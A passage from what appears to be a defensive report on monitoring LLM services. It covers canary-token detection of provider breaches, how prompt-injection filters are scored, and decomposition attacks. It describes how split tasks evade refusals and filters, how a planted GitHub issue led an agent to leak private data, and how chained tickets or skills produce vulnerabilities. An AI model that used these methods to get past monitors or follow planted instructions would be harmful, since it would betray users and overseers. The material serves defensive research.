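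Dragos also mapped the companies behind each service. It put the address of an image in each request, so that any system fetching the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. It also sent slightly faulty requests, and the error messages exposed the chain of companies that had handled them. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way.

Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. In late October, Dragos sent a couple of hundred keys to the provider with the largest breach, each in a separate request, during a few short windows. The attackers stole every key. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers tested some of the keys within hours, then searched for more credentials and tried to add their own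 users. AWS logged tens of thousands of calls.

The same thief seems to have stolen the secrets sent to two of the providers. Someone used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. Dragos could detect this because it had sent both sets. Neither provider could have found it in its own records, because neither knew which secrets the other had received.

On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool driven by a language model, to check that stolen keys still worked. The name ARTEX appears in some of the AWS log entries, and Dragos recommends that defenders search for it. But according to KBY Technologies, only a small fraction of the traffic contained the tools' names, so a rule that relied on the name would miss most of what the attacker did.

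Other leaks needed no break-in. On one marketplace, where requests go to whichever seller asks the lowest price, sellers switched on logging and read what customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no collection or no retention. Automated scanning might explain most of these visits, but not all of them. Someone posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

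After the study, the aggregator OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the label "zero data retention" from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of the withdrawals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the method to run such checks continuously.

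Dragos could not establish exactly where the largest theft took place. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the team concluded that the attacker was copying traffic at the provider's entrance. This is a reasonable inference, but no provider has publicly confirmed it. Several hundred of the 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers, so outsiders can't tell whether they are the same companies.

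Three breaches is also a minimum, because a thief who read the prompts but never used the planted keys or links would not appear in the results. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since those passed through the same systems as the bait. That is very likely right, but the tokens could only show what happened to Dragos's own prompts.

### Keeping prompts and protecting privacy

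To find an attack that runs over days or weeks, a defender needs to keep users' prompts for that long, which makes the stored prompts worth stealing. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) about an incident involving prompts from June and July. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples during software testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Security logs carry the same risk. At NEAR AI, the data the intruder took from the 18 agents included chat history and logs, and two customers' API keys were also in logs.

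Zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't routinely store prompts after processing them, removes much of this risk. An intruder can still read prompts as they pass through, and in two of the three breaches that Dragos found, some of the stolen requests had this setting. The setting also makes the blue team's work harder, because a provider that becomes suspicious of an account in November can't read what the account asked for in October, when a decomposition attack may have begun.

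MiniMax faced this conflict when its monitoring stored web addresses from requests that customers had marked for zero retention. The company has since deleted the stored addresses and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. This restored the privacy customers had asked for, but the company lost whatever warning the monitoring gave it on those routes. The law can also limit what providers record. China's rules for public generative AI services forbid providers from unlawfully keeping input and usage records that identify a user.

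As a compromise, a deployer can keep the text for a short time and the structured fields for longer, with a fingerprint in place of each document. If investigators learn of a malicious email, they can compare fingerprints to find every agent that read an identical copy. They can't use fingerprints to discover a malicious email that nobody has reported, and the comparison misses any copy that differs by even one character.

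Some companies are going further and giving up the ability to read prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a system in which the prompt travels in encrypted form to a protected machine, and only the code inside that machine can read it. The hardware certifies which code is running, and the customer can check the certificate before sending anything. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. The protection depends on the software inside the machine, and NEAR AI acknowledged that its intruder could have observed even requests in confidential mode. A provider that wants to detect misuse in such a system has to build the monitor into the protected code. If the provider publishes that code, both customers and attackers can check what the monitor looks for.

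## Filters that judge one message at a time

The simplest monitor checks whether a single piece of text, such as a user's message or an email that an agent has just opened, contains an attack. It keeps no record of earlier messages. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter sits in front of the model, forwards or blocks each string of text, and gets no information about what the model does afterwards.

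Filters often score text between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an attack. A deployer can set two thresholds on one filter, for example by allowing everything below 0.5, sending scores between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person for review, and blocking the rest.

The deployer also has to choose which text the filter scores. In the payroll example, the filter would have to score the supplier's email, including the hidden text, because the employee's request was harmless.

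### Four ways to score a message

Pattern rules look for words and phrases that attackers often use. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) wrote a set of these rules that gives each text a score. An order to ignore earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, a request for encoded output adds 2.8, and the two together add another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. Other rules subtract points when a text seems to discuss attacks for teaching or research. An analyst can see which rules produced a score. But a request for the steps of a text-message phishing attack scored only 0.9, because the only rule that added points was the one for harmful topics.

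A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Some classifiers only count words and pairs of words. Others are small language models, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Classifiers can pick up patterns that nobody has written down, but some accept only plain conversation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) could not test Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard, another Meta filter, on injections in tool results because neither accepts descriptions of an agent's tools.

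A language-model judge is a general model with written instructions to decide whether a text contains an attack. The defender can add a new kind of attack by describing it in a sentence, without collecting examples or retraining the model. However, this is the most expensive option, because a large model has to process every message a second time.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Fomin's probe takes 4,096 of these numbers from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the model is already running, the probe adds almost no computation. But a deployer that rents a closed model can't access its activations and would have to run a small open model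 alongside it just for the probe.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of screening web pages. Its classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor. The leading commercial models cost between $18.95 and $180.61.

| Filter | What it reads | Running cost | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Words, phrases and formatting | Very low | Finds only patterns that someone has written down |
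| Trained classifier | Wording and nearby context | Low, about $0.18 per 1,000 web pages in one case | Depends on its training examples |
| Language-model judge | The whole text, together with the defender's instructions | High, $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 web pages | Results change with the wording of the instructions |
| Probe | Activations inside a model | Very low if the model is already running | Needs access to the model's internals |

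At these prices, a provider that screened ten million pages a day would pay about $1,800 a day with the small classifier and between $190,000 and $1.8 million with a leading model. Most chat messages are much shorter than a web page, so both bills would be lower in practice, but the leading model would probably still cost a hundred times as much as the classifier.

Making a classifier smaller and cheaper to run can also weaken it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on scams and misinformation inserted into emails and tables. The larger version missed 22 percent and the smaller one missed 90 percent. Each version's threshold was chosen to give a 1 percent false-positive rate on simpler prompts.

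### Ten million messages a day

In the earlier example of a deployer with 10,000 sessions a day, one in a thousand was an attack. A provider may see a much smaller share. Suppose it handles ten million messages a day, 100 of them attacks, and its filter catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of other messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
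| Harmless messages | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The filter raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes a minute to read, the provider needs more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days to read them all. If the provider blocks flagged messages automatically, it turns away about 100,000 legitimate requests a day.

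The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching every attack would add five true alarms, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 50,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless messages.

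Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their best detector. Its precision was 0.893 with one attack for every nine harmless messages, but fell to 0.070 with one for every 999. Attacks in the example above are a hundred times rarer than in the second case.

Only a very large test can show that a false-positive rate is low enough for this kind of traffic. If a filter raised no false alarms on 300,000 harmless messages, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate was below about one in 100,000. The test collections in this section have far fewer harmless messages.

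Most suspicious text in real traffic also appears to be harmless. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.09 million different web pages that a working browser agent's defences had marked as suspicious. Three language models judged each page twice, and the team kept the 5.3 percent of pages that received at least four positive verdicts out of six. The pool mixed pages flagged by a classifier with a sample of pages that matched pattern rules, so 5.3 percent isn't the precision of either method.

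### Testing on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a filter on examples held back from each dataset it was trained on. Fomin compared this with a harder test. He gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 messages, 47 percent of them malicious, including jailbreaks, injected emails and attempts to extract a password. He then trained the probe on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once.

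He measured the results mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual kind of test and 0.912 on the harder one. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

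The average also hides large differences between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 percent on one collection of injections and harmless prompts, but only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent on another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in a set of poisoned tool results, but a probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

One likely reason for the drop is that a filter can learn to recognise where a message came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The old Enron company emails, for example, are all harmless, so a classifier that learns to spot them gets the right answer without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset from the activations that the probe used, and it was right 89 percent of the time. He doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop.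 Removing 14 features he had identified as shortcuts barely changed the results, and seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better did not close the gap.

Fomin also tested ready-made filters from ProtectAI and Deepset, and four versions of a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their results on indirect injections, which arrive in material the model reads for the user.

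| Filter | Indirect injections caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI classifier | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset classifier | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Judge, basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instructions that name indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, instructions with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Fomin's probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

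The judge and the probe ran on a subset of about 10,000 messages, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the first two. The two classifiers fail in opposite ways. ProtectAI's missed most of the injections. Deepset's caught 99.8 percent of attacks of all kinds by flagging almost everything, and a deployer that used it as a filter would block four out of five legitimate messages.

Rewording the judge's instructions raised its detection rate from 11 to 93 percent, with the same model and the same messages. Part of the increase came from making the judge stricter, since the false-positive rate also rose from 1.4 to 18.9 percent. The security-analyst version flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it useless for the office's email assistant. But naming indirect injection in the instructions improved both rates, so better wording can also make the judge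 more accurate. The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might depend less on how its instructions are worded.

The probe's advantage in this table depends on how many false alarms the deployer can accept. Fomin writes that probes beat Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard and the judge on indirect injections when all have the same false-positive rate. His detailed figures support this for Llama Guard and the judge, but not for Prompt Guard 2. At Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the probe caught 20.5 percent of indirect injections and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3 percent. A provider with heavy traffic would need a rate of 0.4 percent or lower.

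### Good averages and bad thresholds

An AUC summarises a filter's performance across all thresholds, but a deployer has to pick one. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages. Eighty of the harmless messages score higher than every attack, and the other 920 score lower than every attack. The AUC is 0.92, because an attack outscores a harmless message in 92 percent of pairs. Suppose also that the deployer can accept a false-positive rate of only 1 percent, or ten false alarms. The threshold then has to be higher than the scores of at least 70 of those 80 messages. That puts it above every attack's score, so the filter catches none of the attacks.

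Akinrele and Gowda found similar cases. On a test whose harmless messages deliberately resembled attacks, a word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.92 but caught only 23 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On a different test, another of their models had an AUC of 0.91 but caught no attacks at the same rate. The second result is weaker evidence because that test had only 40 harmless messages, so a 1 percent limit allowed no false alarms. The first test had 339, which allowed three.

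F1, another common measure, combines the detection rate with precision and is high only when both are high. Most test sets are about half attacks, which makes precision look much better than it would be in real traffic. The filter in the ten-million-message example would have an F1 of about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, but only about 0.002 on the provider's actual traffic.

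A threshold that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. Biswas set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts typed directly to a model, then kept that threshold for other material. One filter, a judge based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, missed 80.5 percent of attacks in which instructions inside a document changed the model's task, such as an order to translate its answer. The judge still had an AUC of 0.909 on these attacks, and its false-positive rate had fallen to 0.1 percent. Its scores for documents were lower overall, so the old threshold was too high. Lowering it would have caught more attacks while keeping false positives within the original 1 percent limit.

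No single threshold would have suited all of Fomin's datasets either. The best one for his probe ranged from 0.01 on some to 0.73 on another. A deployer therefore needs a labelled sample of its own traffic to set the threshold, and should recheck the threshold when an agent starts reading a new kind of material. For example, a threshold that an office tuned on employees' requests may not work for suppliers' emails.

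### Harmless messages about security

Some users get more false alarms than others. Shire and Kim selected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets on subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions to AI models. On an ordinary test, their best detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless messages, but it flagged 31 percent of these prompts. This was a deliberate stress test, so the 31 percent figure doesn't predict the false-positive rate for a typical product, though it might be closer to the rate for a company whose customers are security engineers.

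The blue team is among the people most likely to trigger such a filter. In one example, someone asks for help writing instructions that would help a legal research tool resist hijacking, and a word-counting classifier gave this request an 85 percent probability of being an attack. Simple keyword rules caught only 3.5 percent of attacks in the ordinary test, yet they flagged 23 percent of a larger set of 1,472 harmless prompts, some of which the researchers had written to be difficult.

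Mislabelled prompts are unlikely to explain these results. A second person judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless, without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels in 199 cases.

Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained five times. None reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging fewer than 10 percent of the security-related prompts from public datasets. The best detector flagged about 23 percent on average. Raising the threshold a little doesn't help much because the detectors score many harmless prompts far above it. In one training run, the best detector gave 32 percent of the full harmless set a score of 0.9 or more.

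More training data helped the detector only with familiar kinds of text. The researchers added 419 harmless examples about security and retrained it. Its false-positive rate fell from 48 percent to 0.1 percent on prompts they had written themselves, but stayed at 31 percent on prompts from public datasets. A developer who tested only on their own prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Examples from real users might work better, though the researchers did not test this.

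### Missed attacks with very low scores

Filters can be highly confident that the attacks they miss are safe, so a person who reviews only the doubtful cases may not see those attacks. Biswas tested ProtectAI's classifier and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1 percent, for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks, to 97 percent, for the smaller one on task-changing instructions in documents. Across that range, the filters' average confidence that a missed attack was safe stayed between 0.99 and 1.00.

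The thresholds explain that consistency. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and a filter misses an attack only when its score is below the threshold. Whatever the filter had learned, it therefore had to rate any missed attack as harmless with a confidence of at least 0.972, or at least 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. The number of attacks that scored this low is more informative. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave 69 percent of the task-changing instructions less than a 0.4 percent chance of being an attack. Sending messages with scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 to a reviewer would not have caught any of those.

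Calibration error, a standard check, can miss this failure. It measures how far a filter's probabilities are from what happens. If a filter gives each of 100 messages a 20 percent chance of being an attack, about 20 of them should be attacks. On the test of scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.06, which looks fine, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even a filter that gave every document a score of zero would have had an overall error of only about 0.07. Deployers should ask for the figure on attacks separately.

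Biswas ran the injections in documents against two small language models with no other protection, and about two in five worked. The injections that the filters missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. The filters also responded more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction in a document. This is a problem for the office, because an instruction to attach a file doesn't sound harmful unless the reader knows which file it is and who will receive it.

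### Web pages and their clean copies

Harmless web pages are full of instructions, such as "click here" or "enter your password", so a filter for a browser agent has to tell these apart from orders meant for the agent. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of pages to test this. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. A filter can't do well by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer, because the clean copy shares them. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a real website, and the researchers rewrote the text around it to protect privacy.

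Among the models that worked as judges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1, about 0.91 to 0.92, but it flagged 13.8 to 15.1 percent of the clean pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8 to 4.8 percent of them, but its F1 was lower, at 0.84 to 0.87. Even a very capable judge with general instructions would often interrupt a browsing agent if every alarm stopped the agent.

The small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained did better, with an F1 between 0.93 and 0.98 and false-positive rates between 1.4 and 7.4 percent. But it was trained on 29,500 other pairs from the same benchmark, and the judges were not. Fomin's results suggest that its lead would shrink on pages from another source. The benchmark may overstate the judges' performance too, because the researchers excluded injections that most of a group of leading models failed to recognise.

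Which attacks the judges caught also depended on the page's format. A program can give a model the page's original code, a simplified text version, or the outline that screen readers use. All three contained the full injection, but GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7 percent of attacks in its best single format and 87.7 percent when an alarm in any of the three counted. Reading every page in all three formats would take more computation, and counting an alarm from any format could raise the false-positive rate but not lower it.

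### Using filters with other defences

Attackers who adapt to a particular defence can defeat most published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90 percent. The benchmarks above use fixed collections of attacks, so their detection rates probably overstate how well the filters would do against a determined attacker.

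Filters can still be worth using because many attackers are not so determined. Nasr and colleagues themselves describe filters as limited but useful, because they are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks. A filter works without changing the main model, and a small one costs little to run. If it stops people who copy a known jailbreak from a website, the blue team has more time for the determined ones.

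A separate check can also catch an injection that the model doing the task would follow. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two tests, once to look for an injection and once to carry out a user's task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection when its only job was to look for one. A deployer could therefore have one copy of a model inspect each page before another copy works with it.

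A cheap filter can run first, so that a more expensive judge reads only the messages it flags. In the ten-million-message example, that is about 100,000 messages. At the prices for web pages, judging only these would cost between about $1,900 and $18,000 a day, instead of $190,000 to $1.8 million. If the judge flagged 5 percent of the harmless messages it received, about 5,000 false alarms would remain. That estimate is probably optimistic, because harmless messages that the first filter misclassifies, such as questions about security, may also be hard for the judge to classify. The judge also cannot catch the five attacks that the first filter missed.

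A score can be useful even when it is too low to justify blocking a message. If the supplier's email scores 0.4, the office could let the assistant read it but require an employee's approval before the assistant sends any attachment in the same session. The office could also log the score beside the tool call, with the names of any pattern rules that matched, so that an investigator knows where to look first. Monitors that read the whole conversation can use the scores as one of their inputs. These monitors are needed when an attacker spreads harm over several requests, because a low score may be correct for each request on its own.

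## Why a harmful chain can consist of permitted steps

A phishing campaign needs a copy of a login page, a believable email about passwords and a way to send it to many people. Web developers ask AI models for login pages every day, IT departments ask for password reminders, and charities ask for help with mass mailings. If an attacker makes the same three requests separately, a filter can correctly give each one a low risk score.

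The argument behind this has four premises:

1. The harmful task needs several capabilities, and no single one is enough.
2. Each request supplies only one of them.
3. Honest users also ask for every one of these capabilities, in much the same words.
4. The judge sees only the current request.

If all four hold, the judge has to treat the attacker and the honest user alike. It can block both, which fails the honest user, or allow both, which gives the attacker a piece. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request can't resolve this. If one in a thousand requests for a certain piece comes from an attacker, a perfectly calibrated classifier would give every request for that piece a score of 0.001, far below any threshold a deployer would use.

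Blocking some of these requests at random doesn't help much. If the judge blocks a share p of the requests it can't tell apart, an attacker who needs n pieces and asks once for each fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker splits a task into six requests and the chance p of refusing each one is 1 percent, the judge stops about 6 percent of attacks. To stop half of them, it would have to refuse about 11 percent of honest requests for the same capabilities, and the attacker could still ask again after a refusal.

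The third premise fails when a request carries a telltale detail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives the example of adding rows to a database, which is routine work. A request to insert a backdated row into a table called audit_logs is suspicious, because few honest users want a false date in an audit record. A more accurate classifier helps here because the suspicious detail is in the request's text. To avoid detection, an attacker has to put the operation and the detail in separate requests.

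The third premise also has to hold for every piece. If a task needs one capability that hardly anyone else asks for, the provider can restrict that capability and allow the rest, though the attacker may get it from another provider. Sun and colleagues therefore count a task as splittable only if a filter that sees each request alone should allow all of them. For 91 such tasks, they assembled 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations as the attacks, so a defence can't do well in their tests just by blocking those operations.

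Permitted steps can add up to harm in three ways. A user can split a harmful task into separate requests, an outsider can plant text that steers someone else's agent through ordinary tool calls, and harm can build up in a shared project, such as a codebase.

### A user splits the task

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, compare splitting a task to planning a robot by asking separately about batteries, motors and sensors. They had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions, then asked eight models each question in a separate conversation. The models fully refused 3.2 percent of the questions and partly refused 7.2 percent. A partial refusal may not protect anyone, because the part the model answers can still be useful when combined with other answers. Within two families of open models, the larger models tended to supply more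 useful pieces, so improving a model's ordinary answers may also help attackers.

The attacker combines these answers elsewhere, so the provider has no finished product to inspect. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes this as harm extracted from the system. In their tests, average attack success was twice as high with separate sessions as with a single prompt, though some models showed no such increase.

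A user can also split a task within one conversation. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally to delete all compressed files to save space. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. It would have been harmless if the original still existed, so a judge needs to know the state of the files as well as the wording of the request. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average across eight agents. However, the attackers knew the tools and files in advance, and the researchers wrote the earlier turns of each conversation themselves instead of having the tested agent carry them out.

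Kothamasu and colleagues built the DecompBench benchmark from tasks designed to be split. They listed 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 attack templates by hand. Each template is a graph in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so no single action completes the attack. Software filled in the templates with actions from the list, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the results into 253 tasks for an agent in a simulated company. The tasks include stealing data, altering invoices and falsifying audit records. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average, for a total of 1,522.

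Three guard models, filters such as Llama Guard, judged each subtask without seeing the others. On average they labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 percent of the subtasks harmless, so each guard flagged about 40 to 50. Even if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, roughly four in five tasks would have had no flagged subtasks. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with each guard at least 94 percent of the time.

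The researchers then gave seven agents each task, both whole and split into subtasks. They cleared the conversation after every subtask, to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time, so only the changes already made to files and services connected one step to the next. In the table, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined at least one subtask, and a task counts as completed only if the agent met every condition for success.

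| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

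Safety refusals nearly disappeared on split tasks and accounted for at most a third of the remaining failures. Most failures happened because the agent made a mistake, such as misusing a service. These mistakes give defenders little assurance, since a more reliable agent would make fewer of them.

Splitting a task also makes it easier, which explains part of the rise in completed attacks. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7 percent of them, half its rate on split tasks. A small Llama model with its safety training removed completed no tasks, even though it refused none.

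Splitting tasks reduces refusals so much in DecompBench partly because its whole tasks state the harmful act openly. On an older benchmark, GPT-5-mini refused 46 percent of whole tasks and 24 percent of split ones, a much smaller drop. An attacker who described a whole task more discreetly might not need to split it as much.

### Planted text steers an agent

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) divide a theft through planted text into three phases. The agent reads outside content that contains the instructions, then reads private data, and then sends that data out. They tested 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and confirmed that 1,062 could perform at least one phase. Of these, 472 could only bring in outside text, 391 could only read private data, 180 could only send data out, and only two could do all three.

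A company that reviews tools one at a time would therefore rarely find one that can carry out the whole theft. It would find a search tool, a file reader and a mail sender, all of which employees need. The danger comes from connecting them to the same agent.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with a user who had one public and several private code repositories. Anyone could post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository, and the researchers posted one designed to make an agent leak private data. When the user asked an agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one and fetched information from the private repositories. It then published that information, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed change to the public repository. The official GitHub server worked as intended throughout. The agent's software asks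 for approval of each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose to always allow tool calls.

The composition argument applies to the tool calls here, but not fully to the planted text. Reading an issue, reading a private file and proposing a change all have honest uses. But the issue contains an order to an AI agent, which a good filter on incoming text could catch, while it would have no such chance against a well-split task. If the filter misses the order, the defender may have less time to act than with a split task. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the median harm window was ten messages for split tasks and two for prompt injections.

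### Harm builds up in a shared product

An attacker with access to a software team's task list can get a coding agent to build a weakness into the product without asking for one. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this with 199 chains of three tickets, the short work orders that programmers receive. In one chain, the first ticket adds a free-form field to user accounts, the next lets users edit it, and the last fixes a bug that kept edits from being saved. Afterwards, any logged-in user can store arbitrary data in their own account record, and other parts of the program may later trust that data.

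Every chain came with a program that tried to exploit the finished application. Steinberg and Gal kept a chain only if the reference code was secure after one or two tickets and vulnerable after all three, so the earlier tickets alone were not enough to create the flaw. Nine coding agents then worked through the tickets, starting a new session for each. Depending on the agent, between 53.3 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) and 85.9 percent (GPT-5.3) of the working results were exploitable. The agents refused only twice in nearly 1,800 runs. Because the chains were selected from about 400 candidates, these rates don't show how often ordinary tickets produce such flaws.

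Four of the agents also received the full change as a single request, and only 0 to 20.4 percent of the results were vulnerable. The Claude models mostly refused, while OpenAI's mostly wrote a safer version. Steinberg and Gal say these requests described only what to build, but in the refusals they print, Claude objects that the request explicitly asks for a vulnerability. If some requests did state the harmful purpose, the comparison measures the effect of hiding that purpose as well as splitting the work.

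The paper reports that letting an agent remember the earlier tickets closed about half of the gap between split and single requests, but its figures suggest less. For the four agents with both measurements, memory closed between about 4 and 35 percent of the gap. GPT-5.4 produced exploitable code in 59.8 percent of chains with full memory, compared with 61.8 percent without it.

The finished code should be easier to judge, because a reviewer can see all the changes at once. Yet ten AI reviewers, asked to act as senior engineers doing a normal review, approved 24.8 percent of the vulnerable changes on average. The best approved 9.5 percent and the worst 38.2 percent. The average fell to 16.4 percent when the reviewers had the entire codebase. When four of these reviewers and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, were told to look for a working attack, they missed between 3.0 and 17.6 percent.

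Those instructions take almost no effort to add, but they produce some false alarms. With them, Gemma-4-E4B caught 88.4 percent of the vulnerable changes and flagged 4.6 percent of 608 real changes that open-source projects had accepted. The study counts all of the flagged accepted changes as false alarms, although an accepted change can contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. The attacks were not designed to evade a reviewer with these instructions, so a determined attacker might do better.

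An agent's add-ons can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular jobs. In one of their examples, three skills help a doctor review prescriptions. One plays down a drug that the patient recently stopped taking, another lowers the severity rating of interactions with that drug, and a third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. As a result, the doctor never sees a serious warning. Each change has a plausible medical reason, and each skill passes a security scan.

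Scanning the whole set of skills together barely helped three scanners, which approved 82 to 83 percent of the altered sets, compared with 83 to 88 percent of the originals. Another scanner did better by describing what each skill does, working out their combined effect and constructing a hypothetical case in which that effect would cause harm. It cut approvals by more than 30 percentage points when the skills acted one after another, but by less when their effects were independent.

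### Information that could resolve the ambiguity

Sometimes the order of the steps alone makes a chain harmful. In the example of the deleted document, the same three actions would not damage the document if the agent cleared out the compressed files first. To catch the harmful order, a monitor would have to remember that the last compressed file was now the only copy.

Data flow gives stronger evidence of attacks that use planted text, because the theft has to move private data to somewhere the attacker can read it. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the GitHub attack even if nobody had recognised the malicious issue. But it would also interrupt developers with a good reason to work on two repositories, and because it applies to each session separately, it wouldn't stop an attacker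 from saving data in one session and using it in the next.

Knowing the purpose of a task helps identify a harmful chain when the user is honest. For example, an agent asked to look at open issues has no apparent reason to publish someone's salary. But a malicious user can invent a purpose. Isak and Dressman argue for tracking what a user has obtained separately from what the user claims to want. Permission for one specific job, granted by someone other than the user, would be harder to fake than an explanation in a prompt.

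When someone requests the login page, the email and the mailing script in different sessions, a provider can consider them together if it knows that the requests came from one person. Sun and colleagues examine what happens when the attacker uses accounts that the provider can't connect. They also warn that a provider can mistakenly combine requests from unrelated people and see an attack that nobody is planning.

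Defenders who can test the final product don't always need to determine intent. A team that finds an exploitable flaw in its code should fix it whether a malicious insider planned the tickets that produced it or an honest manager wrote them without seeing the risk. Defenders can test codebases and sets of skills because they have them, but a provider can't test what a customer assembles from its answers on a private computer.

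## Monitors that read a whole session

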